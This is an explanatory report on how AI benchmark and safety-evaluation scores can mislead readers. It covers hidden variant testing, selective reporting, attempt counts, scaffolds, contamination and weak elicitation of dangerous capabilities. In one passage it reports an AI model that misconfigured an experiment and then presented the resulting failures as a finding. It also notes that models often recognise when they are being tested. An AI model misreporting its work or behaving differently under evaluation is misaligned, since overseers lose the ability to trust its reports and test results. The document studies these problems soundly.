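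LMArena pointed out that the error bars on the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, since the copies were the same model, but it supports the original complaint. Noise was enough to move a model past four competitors, and a developer allowed to keep the better score would have reported a higher score because of it. For the larger model, the gap is 38 points. If the published error bars are the usual 95 percent intervals, the scores of two equal models would differ by that much only about 3 percent of the time, so the variants probably did differ. Two pairs of models are far too few to estimate how much a developer would gain by picking the best of 27 variants.

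#### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private score, with no option to withdraw one, and to cap the number of variants tested at a time, suggesting a limit of three. LMArena replied that its rules had allowed testing before release since March 2024 and that any developer could do it. It then promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear on this point. That may be why the team found no university laboratories testing privately.

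Arena did not adopt the main recommendation. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model partway through, and it does not require a public count of the variants. Two other changes help. If a developer tested a model anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough users have voted on the public version. To prevent a repeat of what happened with Maverick, a developer that wants a score listed before the official release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

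New votes help correct for luck, because the new voters had no part in choosing the winner. The correction is slower if the old votes stay in the calculation. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones still leaves 60 percent of the original inflation. Outsiders can also check whether a preliminary score drops after release, as selection would cause it to, although a single drop could be chance. New votes don't remove the advantage of having tried many variants to find one that Arena's users like.

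### Why similar variants inflate a score less

The calculation so far assumes that each variant's luck is independent, which overstates the excess on a benchmark with fixed questions. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so if the test happens to suit one of them, it probably suits them all. Picking the best score benefits only from the luck that the variants don't share. If the scores of every pair of variants have a correlation of *r* (0 for unrelated luck, 1 for identical luck), the average excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). For the best of 27 variants, it falls from 2.0 standard errors to about 1.3 when *r* is 0.56, and to about 0.75 when *r* is 0.86.

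Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, apply this to the claim readers care about most, that a developer's model beats a particular rival. They work out how often luck alone would produce a given lead if the developer had secretly picked the best of *k* variants. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

Pr(*M* > *m*) = E[ 1 − Φ( (*m* − *G*) / √(1 − *r*) )ᵏ ]

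The terms are as follows.

- *M* is the lead of the best variant over the rival, and *m* is the lead that the leaderboard shows. Both are in units of one model's standard error.
- *G* is the luck common to all the variants' leads. It includes the rival's luck, because a bad run for the rival raises every variant's lead at once.
- √(1 − *r*) is the typical size of the luck that belongs to one variant alone.
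- Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. Here it gives the chance that one variant's lead stays at or below *m*, for a given value of *G*. Raised to the power *k*, it gives the chance that all of them do, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one gets past *m*.
- E means averaging over all the values that *G* could take.

The formula assumes that every variant is exactly as good as the rival. If some variants were worse and none were better, luck would produce a lead less often, so a lead that passes this test would pass in those cases too. As *r* approaches 1, the variants' scores rise and fall together, so the developer gains nothing by increasing *k*, the number of variants tested.

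Yang and Chen used Meta's 27 variants as a reference number. A single model needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors, measured on the difference between the two scores, for luck to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 5 percent level. For the best of 27 variants, the required lead rises to between 2.31 and 2.77 standard errors in their scenarios. Because the variants are correlated, 27 of them are equivalent to only about 5 to 19 independent tries. The equivalent number is 18.5 if the variants correlate at 0.42, 14.0 at 0.56, 9.2 at 0.71 and 4.8 at 0.86.

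The right correlation to use depends on what one counts as luck. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and ran them on two benchmarks, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319 mathematics problems. Pooling all the questions gave a correlation of about 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two benchmarks gives them equal weight, and most of the luck in that average comes from the shorter test. The five versions disagreed a lot on the mathematics problems, so the correlation for the average score was only 0.46. It was 0.92 when Yang and Chen instead treated MMLU's 57 subjects as what could have varied by chance. The same five models could therefore fall near either end of the range from 5 to 19.

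The discount also doesn't apply neatly to Arena, where the 27 variants turned up. Different users vote on different variants there, so even identical copies can score differently by chance, as Cohere's two copies did. Yang and Chen estimated correlations close to zero for Arena scores, and the correction for each hidden variant is largest when correlations are that low. They caution that this estimate partly reflects how Arena collects its data. Even with that caveat, the figure of 5 doesn't justify excusing Meta's 27 variants.

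#### Most small leads fail before any correction

Yang and Chen then audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of openly available models. Using 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions, they checked 394 claims that one model beat the model ranked just below it. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming that no results had been hidden. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of the lead needed to support a claim from a single test with no hidden results.

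The most useful check for an ordinary reader is probably to compare a model's lead with the margin of error before asking how many variants the developer tried. If the lead is smaller than that margin, the result doesn't support the claim that the model is ahead, even if the developer reported everything.

Hidden variants matter for the few leads large enough to survive. If there were 27 variants with a correlation of at least 0.56, two of the three remaining claims would lose their support. The third fell outside the range where the formula works, but a cruder and stricter correction still supported it. Yang and Chen found that, at that correlation, the top-ranked model's lead would hold with up to 17 variants, or eight after a stricter allowance for uncertainty in the other inputs. On a later version of the leaderboard, a claim with a lead of 3.01 standard errors held under every correction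 in the main audit.

The approach resembles one that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1979 for published studies, which calculated how many unpublished failed experiments it would take to overturn a result. Like his, it cannot reveal what was left out. It does not estimate how many variants a developer tested or show that the developer tested any, and an outsider also has to guess the correlation. A lead that fails the test may still be genuine. The guarantee covers only a fixed set of candidates, but a developer may look at the scores, build a new variant in response and test again.

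Public records don't show how many candidates were behind a given model. The same leaderboard's submission history lists 10,019 entries from 1,663 organisations, an average of six each, and about 3 percent of the organisations had submitted at least 27. These counts cover whole organisations and include only open submissions, so the number of candidates behind one model could be smaller or larger.

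### Which benchmarks did the developer publish?

Developers choose the benchmarks in a launch table from many available tests. Suppose a developer runs its model and a rival on 20 independent benchmarks, and each model is equally likely to score higher on any of them. The developer's model will score higher on at least eight about 87 percent of the time. Eight results are enough to fill a launch table, so the developer could publish only those, and its model would lead in every row with every number accurate.

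Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite earlier work for their claim that developers leave out weaker results. They do not track which rows a developer added to or dropped from its results table from one release to the next, so they can't show how common the practice is or how much it flatters the models. They do list the benchmarks Anthropic highlighted when it launched Claude Fable 5, which were two in programming, one in cybersecurity, and Anthropic's own biology test. A programmer or a biologist can learn something from this selection, but someone who wants help with everyday tasks can learn very little. The selection is not evidence that Anthropic hid a bad result.

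Missing benchmarks are the easiest omission for outsiders to check, using only old launch posts. Readers can first check whether every benchmark in the table for the developer's previous model appears in the new one. If a benchmark was dropped just as rivals pulled ahead on it, they have reason to ask why. They can then compare the tables that competitors published around the same time. If three developers report a benchmark and a fourth doesn't, the fourth has probably run it, since its staff read the same announcements. Finally, readers can look for an independent score on the missing benchmark and, if someone has published one, use it to see how the model performed.

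A score may be missing from the table for an innocent reason. Models may already get nearly full marks on the benchmark, its answers may have leaked into training data, or it may cost too much to run. A developer can give such a reason in one sentence, and the reason is more convincing if the developer gave it before its models fell behind on the benchmark.

The check works poorly for benchmarks that a developer builds itself. Competitors don't report results on them, so there is nothing to compare, and if the developer abandons one, no published table shows that it is missing. The check also misses results that no one expected to see. Only a list of tests registered in advance would reveal those.

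### Which attempts did the developer count?

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows why a count of successes needs a denominator, the total number of attempts. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that they contain 372 results that either resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them. The manuscripts do not show how many problems the model failed to solve.

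OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), dated 7 October, the day after the release, also attributes this figure to the company. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9 percent.

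The rate is approximate because OpenAI rounded the number of problems to 4,000, and the 372 are groups of related results, which may not match the problems one for one. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 would give 18 percent but would count some achievements more than once. The 372 also include partial progress, so the rate for complete solutions must be lower than 9 percent unless very few results were partial.

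Leaving out a model's failed proof attempts doesn't make the reported proofs any less valid, and it misleads only readers who want to know how often the model succeeds. Selection does more harm with noisy scores, because reporting only the best of many makes the score itself too high.

Reporting how many problems the model attempted lets readers calculate its success rate and judge it for their own purposes. A mathematician deciding whether to give the model a problem could expect it to succeed about one time in eleven, provided the problem resembles the 4,000 attempted. If OpenAI chose problems that looked within reach, the odds for a problem picked at random would be worse. A research manager might find 9 percent extraordinary, given that these were open problems that human specialists had not solved.

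The number of attempts at each problem also matters. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving each problem on any independent try would solve nearly 10 percent of them with ten tries at each, so the same headline result could come from a strong model or from a weaker one using a great deal of computing power. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt given to a single AI agent. That rules out lengthy human coaching for those results. But the statement describes how the successful answers were produced, and a developer could run the same prompt several times, so the clearest disclosure would also give the number of runs per problem.

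An outsider could not have worked out any of these figures from the papers. A reader might notice that a famous problem was missing, but could not tell whether the model had failed at it or never been tested on it. In this respect OpenAI did better than the makers of most demonstration videos, or a developer that tests dozens of variants and reports one.

Once a model is available, other people can partly check an ordinary benchmark score by running the test again. If the developer published its luckiest run, repeat runs will score lower on average. One lower result means little, and consistently lower results can also come from different test settings, so the check can raise suspicion of selective reporting but can't prove it. Outsiders can't run this check on a model that only the company can use, like the one behind the 722 manuscripts. They can only look for a plain statement of how many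 problems the developer tried, how many times it tried each one, and whether it decided what would count as a success before it saw the answers.

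## How to check the way a score was produced and compared

A developer can publish every result it has and still mislead readers about what the numbers measure. A percentage in a launch table depends on how many tries the model had, how long it could think, what software it worked with and which questions the testers used. Developers usually put these conditions in the footnotes, if they give them at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for a new flagship model, has 17 footnotes, and several change what the scores in its tables mean.

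### How many attempts, and who picks the answer?

A model can give different answers to the same question, so testers have to decide how to score its attempts. One-attempt accuracy (often written pass@1) is the share of questions the model gets right on a single try. Testers often average it over several tries to make it steadier. Pass@k is the share of questions the model gets right at least once in *k* tries. In a majority vote (cons@k, for "consensus"), the model tries each question *k* times and submits its most common answer.

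Suppose a model tries each of 100 questions five times, and that whenever it gets a question wrong it gives the same wrong answer.

| Questions | Right answers in five tries | Points for one-attempt accuracy | Points for majority vote | Points for any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 3 | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **62%** | **70%** | **90%** |

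The developer could truthfully report 62, 70 or 90 percent. A cautious customer might prefer a fourth figure, 40 percent, which is the share of questions the model got right every time.

The 90 percent is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. A programmer with good automated tests can run five attempts and keep the one that passes, but a patient with a medical question has no such test. A majority vote needs no outside check, but it takes five times as much computing as a single attempt and lowers the score on questions the model usually gets wrong, like the 20 in the third row.

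OpenAI gives two of these figures for SRE-Bench, a test of whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9 percent in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four. If Sol had had a 55.9 percent chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96 percent within four independent attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). It solved far fewer, so it must have kept failing most of the tasks it failed the first time, which the one-attempt score alone does not show.

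### Computing and scaffold

Many models now have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think before they act. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six effort settings on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test and published these results, also used two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. Four of the six settings show the pattern.

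| Reasoning effort | ARC Prize's standard scaffold | Scaffold using OpenAI's own features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard scaffold, raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score. It also made the run cheaper, perhaps because a model that plans better needs fewer moves, so reporting the effort setting does not replace reporting the cost, or vice versa. OpenAI states in its launch post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Different rows of its table may therefore come from different settings, and a customer who uses one setting may not get all the listed scores. Taking the highest score from several runs also favours lucky runs, just as taking the highest score from several model variants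 favours lucky variants.

The scaffold made an even bigger difference. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra scored 96.7 percent at no reasoning effort, 34 points more than at maximum effort without them.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each move in a game, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, as it does in its own products. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced roughly one-sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that generic scaffolds can badly understate what a model can do.

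That complaint is fair, but ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard scaffold, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize now reports both results. Programmers who build on OpenAI's service can switch on the same features, so the 99.9 percent result reflects a product they can buy. But someone comparing Astra with a rival needs to know what scaffold and features the rival was tested with.

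Scaffolds can also distort comparisons over time. The Remote Labor Index uses human judges to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. At its release, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, but the newer models also had stronger scaffolds. The rise is real progress by the whole system, but the two figures alone don't show how much of it came from the model.

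### Which questions, and had the model seen them?

Two scores on the same benchmark may come from different questions. With the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games but 7.8 percent on the main leaderboard, which uses games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. For OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work without internet access and gave credit for partly completed tasks. Both choices may be reasonable, but the result shouldn't be compared with a score on the full test.

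Refusals change the set of questions too. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 72 of the others right, it scores 72 percent when refusals count as failures and 90 percent when the tester drops them. OpenAI left Claude Fable out of three biology and chemistry rows because the model refused most of the questions. On a health benchmark, OpenAI had another Anthropic model answer the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. A reader would need the footnotes to know that this score came from two models.

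A high score can also come from memory. If test questions end up in a model's training data (testers call this contamination), the model may recall answers that it couldn't work out. A milder form, which is harder to detect, is choosing training examples that closely resemble the test's tasks. This would have much the same effect without copying any questions. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that developers do this for SWE-Bench, a popular programming test.

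The best way to check a score is to test the model on new questions. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the older flaws might have appeared in models' training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed in the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0 percent. The 61-point gap can't all be attributed to memorization, because the new version demands full control of the attacked program, and OpenAI warns that some of its flaws may not allow that. But a customer who wants to know how the model would do on future flaws should give more weight to the 39 percent score.

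Keeping the test questions secret also helps, but only if the developer can't see them either. NIST, the US standards agency, has started a programme that tests models on data they have never seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

### FrontierMath and the question of ownership

The best-known dispute about benchmark ownership concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, hired expert mathematicians to write the problems, and OpenAI paid for the work. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch was setting some aside that OpenAI could not see. OpenAI had promised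 only verbally not to train on the benchmark.

When OpenAI announced o3, it said the model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, while no earlier model had passed 2 percent. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch tested the released model, which solved about 10 percent.

There are several innocent explanations, and the checks above cover most of them. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power. The questions also differed, since Epoch tested o3 on 290 problems and an earlier version of the benchmark had 180. The model changed between December and April too, because OpenAI tuned the public version for everyday use and speed. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure close to Epoch's. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems.

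Branford and Kraft nonetheless call the case a scandal and argue that such a deal undermines the conditions for trustworthy testing. They are right about the secrecy. Anyone who read the 25 percent score in December would have thought FrontierMath was an independent test, and a buyer who relied on that score in April got a model that did less than half as well under Epoch's conditions. But paying for a test is not wrong in itself, since hard benchmarks are expensive and few others will fund them. The sponsor should disclose that it paid and what it could see, and a written agreement is better evidence than a verbal one.

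The benchmark no longer separates the best models. Epoch added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the top score was about 5 percent. It declared the tier saturated in September 2026, after Astra scored 97.6 percent. The 15-point drop in o3's score still shows how far a score can fall when someone else runs the test, but given these later results, it has no bearing on whether AI can do hard mathematics.

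### Margins of error, and figures that move

On DeepSWE, a programming test, OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 74.1 percent, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8 and Claude Opus 5 73.7. The table has no error bars. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI told Fortune most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, so the three models are effectively tied on this test. NIST has published a statistical method for estimating this noise more precisely, which it tried on 22 models and three benchmarks.

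Scores on small tests are especially sensitive to one or two answers. Three of the Tier 4 scores in OpenAI's table, 97.6, 87.8 and 73.2 percent, match 40, 36 and 30 right answers out of 41. If the set has 41 problems, each is worth about 2.4 points.

Published figures can also change after the launch. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found five altered numbers, according to TNW. Claude Fable 5.1's Tier 4 score went from 87.8 to 78 and then to 83 percent. Astra's rate of made-up statements on an internal test went from 4.2 to 2 percent and back again. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests until a number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought the changes were more ordinary, because settings and grading often keep changing in the last hours before a launch. Chen suggested that companies explain what changed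 whenever they revise a figure, which would help whichever explanation is right. Until they do, anyone who relies on a launch table should save a dated copy.

The model behind a score may change too. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw signs in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse within days, after OpenAI altered it.

### Did rivals take the same test?

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 beside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was tested with a scaffold that included OpenAI's features, while Sol was tested with the standard one. A footnote disclosed Astra's scaffold but not that Sol's was different. News outlets, including TNW, repeated the comparison. TNW later published a correction giving the like-for-like scores as 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol.

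OpenAI had known since July that its scaffold nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. If the effect on the unpublished games was similar, Sol would have scored about 22 percent with the scaffold, and the table would have shown 99.9 against 22. That is still a large improvement, so the unequal comparison exaggerated a real advance. The same row gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2 percent, but TNW notes that Opus 5 cleared every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia. The row is therefore a poor guide to how the two companies' models compare.

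Unequal limits have a similar effect. On the newer ExploitBench flaws, the table listed 5.5 percent for Sol and 39.0 percent for Astra, a sevenfold difference. OpenAI explained in a footnote that a 300-turn limit had held Sol back, and that Sol scored 11.5 percent when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is a little over three times that.

There are two sound ways to compare models. One is to run them all in the same scaffold, as Epoch did in the FrontierMath results covered by The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, where every model also ran at maximum effort. The other is to give each model the scaffold that suits it best, taking similar care with each. The second is closer to what customers buy, but it depends on a developer working as hard on a rival's model as on its own, and outsiders have little reason to assume it has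 done so.

### What a tie can hide about work

Even a fair and accurate score can mislead people about how useful a model will be. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and such averages can hide large differences between fields. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable was ahead on software, by 167 to 164.

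Epoch has also tested models on tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Its graders check each result by hand against a list of what they would expect from an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on the work tasks Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable scored 17 points higher. The tie on the index therefore did not mean that the two models were interchangeable, at least for work like Epoch's.

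The manager would also be wrong to conclude from the 65 percent that Astra could take over about two-thirds of the work. None of the six models fully met Epoch's standard on any task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that a task is ready to hand over only at 100 percent, because below that a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In that earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their word limits so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding. Such a report could earn marks for structure, code and charts and still be worse than no report for someone who trusted it.

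The study's October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and all of them came from one small research organisation, which also did the grading. A law firm or a factory might see a different gap, or none. The study does show that two models with equal scores on a broad index can perform very differently on a particular employer's work. A buyer can find out by trying both on a sample of its own jobs.

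### What the official guidance asks for

NIST announced a draft of its voluntary guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guide is for developers and outside testers, and covers how to choose goals and benchmarks, run the test, and analyze and report results. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers responded with findings on how reliable AI agents are.

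In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network asks testers to write down what they are measuring, and why, before running any tests. They should score every model by the same criteria, though prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. If testers adjust the test as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If software does the grading, they should check a sample against human judgement.

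A developer that followed this advice would have had to record most of the details disputed in the o3 and Astra cases. But the network wrote it for outside evaluators and did not cover how to interpret results. It also referred readers elsewhere for the particular problems of testing agents, even though agents are now what developers advertise most. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is firmer, though companies choose whether to sign it. According to the network, the code requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to reflect real conditions.

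Current practice falls well short of this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research with some independence. Developers had released the code for 83 percent of the systems, but had released the random seeds or logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run for only 38 percent. Benchmarks have similar problems. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch published verdicts on four benchmarks in October 2026 and judged three of them flawed. Epoch could not find enough information to reach a verdict on another four.

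## How to check reports on dangerous abilities and safety

Developers want high scores when they sell a model, but when they have to show it is safe to release, they want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone grow a pathogen. Weak elicitation, meaning testing that fails to bring out what the model can do, can produce those low scores even if every statement in the report is true.

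### One model, two scores

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The tester limits the model's work on each task by capping the number of tokens, or fragments of words, it can read and write.

| Tasks | Tokens the model needs per task | Solved with a cap of 1 million | Solved with a cap of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Up to 1 million | 35 | 35 |
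| 25 | 1 to 10 million | 0 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 to 50 million | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | Beyond the model at either cap | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **35%** | **80%** |

With the smaller cap, the developer can release the model without the safeguards and still meet the exact wording of its promise. The 45-point error is also larger than chance usually produces. On a 100-question test, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 10 points at most. A longer test would shrink that gain, but it would not correct a cap that is too low.

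*More compute, more capability*, from UK AISI, shows that real gaps can be this large. The institute, a British government body that tests AI models, estimated the longest hacking tasks that the best models could finish 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because UK AISI gives the longest task in the set as 12 hours. But the institute also ran a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

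Extra computing doesn't always raise a model's score. On a health benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Readers need to know whether the score was still rising when the test stopped, because a score that was still rising is only a minimum. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paper behind the institute's post, adds that a fixed budget can understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. A developer that keeps the same budget from one release to the next may therefore miss some of the increase in danger.

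Repeated attempts also matter, but how much depends on the crime. A hacker will know when an attempt has worked, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may need weeks to discover that it was wrong, so the score for a single attempt is a better measure of that risk.

Safeguards can also lower a score. If a model refuses most of the questions, the result reflects its safeguards and doesn't show its underlying ability. OpenAI switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's biological content filters when the biosecurity group SecureBio tested the model before its limited release in June 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model was highly capable on all of the group's biology benchmarks. Outsiders without such an arrangement may not know which model they are testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez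 (2026) reports that Anthropic changed course in June 2026 after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests to its most capable model. A tester unaware of the downgrades would have underestimated that model.

Some tests probably exceed what most criminals could manage, and a developer could reasonably object that no real criminal will have 50 million tokens for every task and a model without filters. But computing gets cheaper, people find ways round filters, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are public. It is therefore sensible to report both scores and explain which one the safety decision rests on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Recent models also often identify a situation as a likely test, as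 Bengio and colleagues warn, so a good safety score may not show how a model will behave in real use.

### What STREAM lets a reader check

Readers can spot weak elicitation only if the developer describes its methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., August 2025) proposes a standard for describing benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Most of its eight authors worked at METR and SecureBio, which test models for dangerous abilities, or at the research centre GovAI. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six areas.

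| Area | What the developer must report | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The danger each test bears on, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question | Whether the test has much to do with the danger |
| Test construction and grading (9) | The number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers | Whether the test is big enough, and whether the developer altered a published one |
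| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to get its best performance | Whether the tester tried hard, on the model that people can use |
| Performance (3) | Typical or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether the result depends on luck or on one setting |
| Baselines (5) | Scores from human experts, or another comparison with reasons for choosing it | Whether the score is high or low |
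| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, time allowed for review, and disagreements | Whether the tests could have led to a different decision |

The standard uses an invented example to show how a "rule-out" score works. Before the test, the developer tells an outside body that a score below 60 percent, the level of a science undergraduate, will count as strong evidence that the model can't give expert help with laboratory problems. A multiple-choice test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails the test would probably fail in the laboratory too. A score above 60 percent would be only weak evidence of danger and would call for more tests. A score of 55 percent can't rule out the ability unless the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance.

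STREAM grades how well a developer reports its tests, not how safe the model is. A developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and get full marks, though an expert could see the flaws from the description. The standard also leaves out red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps human volunteers. Compliance is voluntary. California forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can leave a lot out of a report without saying anything false.

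### What three detailed reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, applied it to three reports that developers had published that spring, before STREAM existed. These were OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because the three were among the most detailed available. Two analysts independently graded most of the tests, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object before the grades became final.

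Of the 23 criteria that the study counted, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven criteria even in part. Companies met fewer criteria for individual tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only eight of 22 for another. Google met at most five of 19 for any test, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23.

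None of the three developers gave a sample question. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only the recall of facts. Knowing the number of questions does let readers estimate the margin of error, which is about 17 points either way for a score of 50 percent. None of the developers fully described its elicitation, so readers could not judge how hard the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities.

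The o3 report shows how a test's format can hide an increase in ability. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. Both models may have scored too close to the easier version's ceiling for it to separate them. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report.

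Unlike the other two, Google reported margins of error for its virology results, but it left out the scores of human experts. Reed and colleagues added those scores from other research. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison favors Gemini on the virology test because the experts took the harder version, but it is still more worrying than Google's own chart, which compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models.

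No developer said concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came closest by publishing a threshold for each test. Reed and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps. Developers may not have thought to include some details, or may have feared helping attackers, giving away commercial secrets or letting test questions leak into training data. Some also prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which makes it harder to say in advance what would change their minds. None of these reasons explains leaving out expert scores that other researchers had already published.

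Three reports from one spring are too few to represent the whole industry, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still listed a lack of detail in public safety results as a problem, but it relied on research from 2025, including STREAM itself. There has been some progress on elicitation. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Maximum effort is the right setting for this purpose, but "upper bound" is too strong, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might still raise the score. OpenAI's earlier o3 report more accurately described evaluations as a "lower bound".

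Newer guidance also covers unreported results. *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026) proposes that testers disclose whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and whether the reported scores came from the version the developer released. Under this proposal, a safety team that tested five versions and reported the least alarming one would have to say so. Testers would also disclose what legal or strategic limits affected publication.

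### Missing and thin reports

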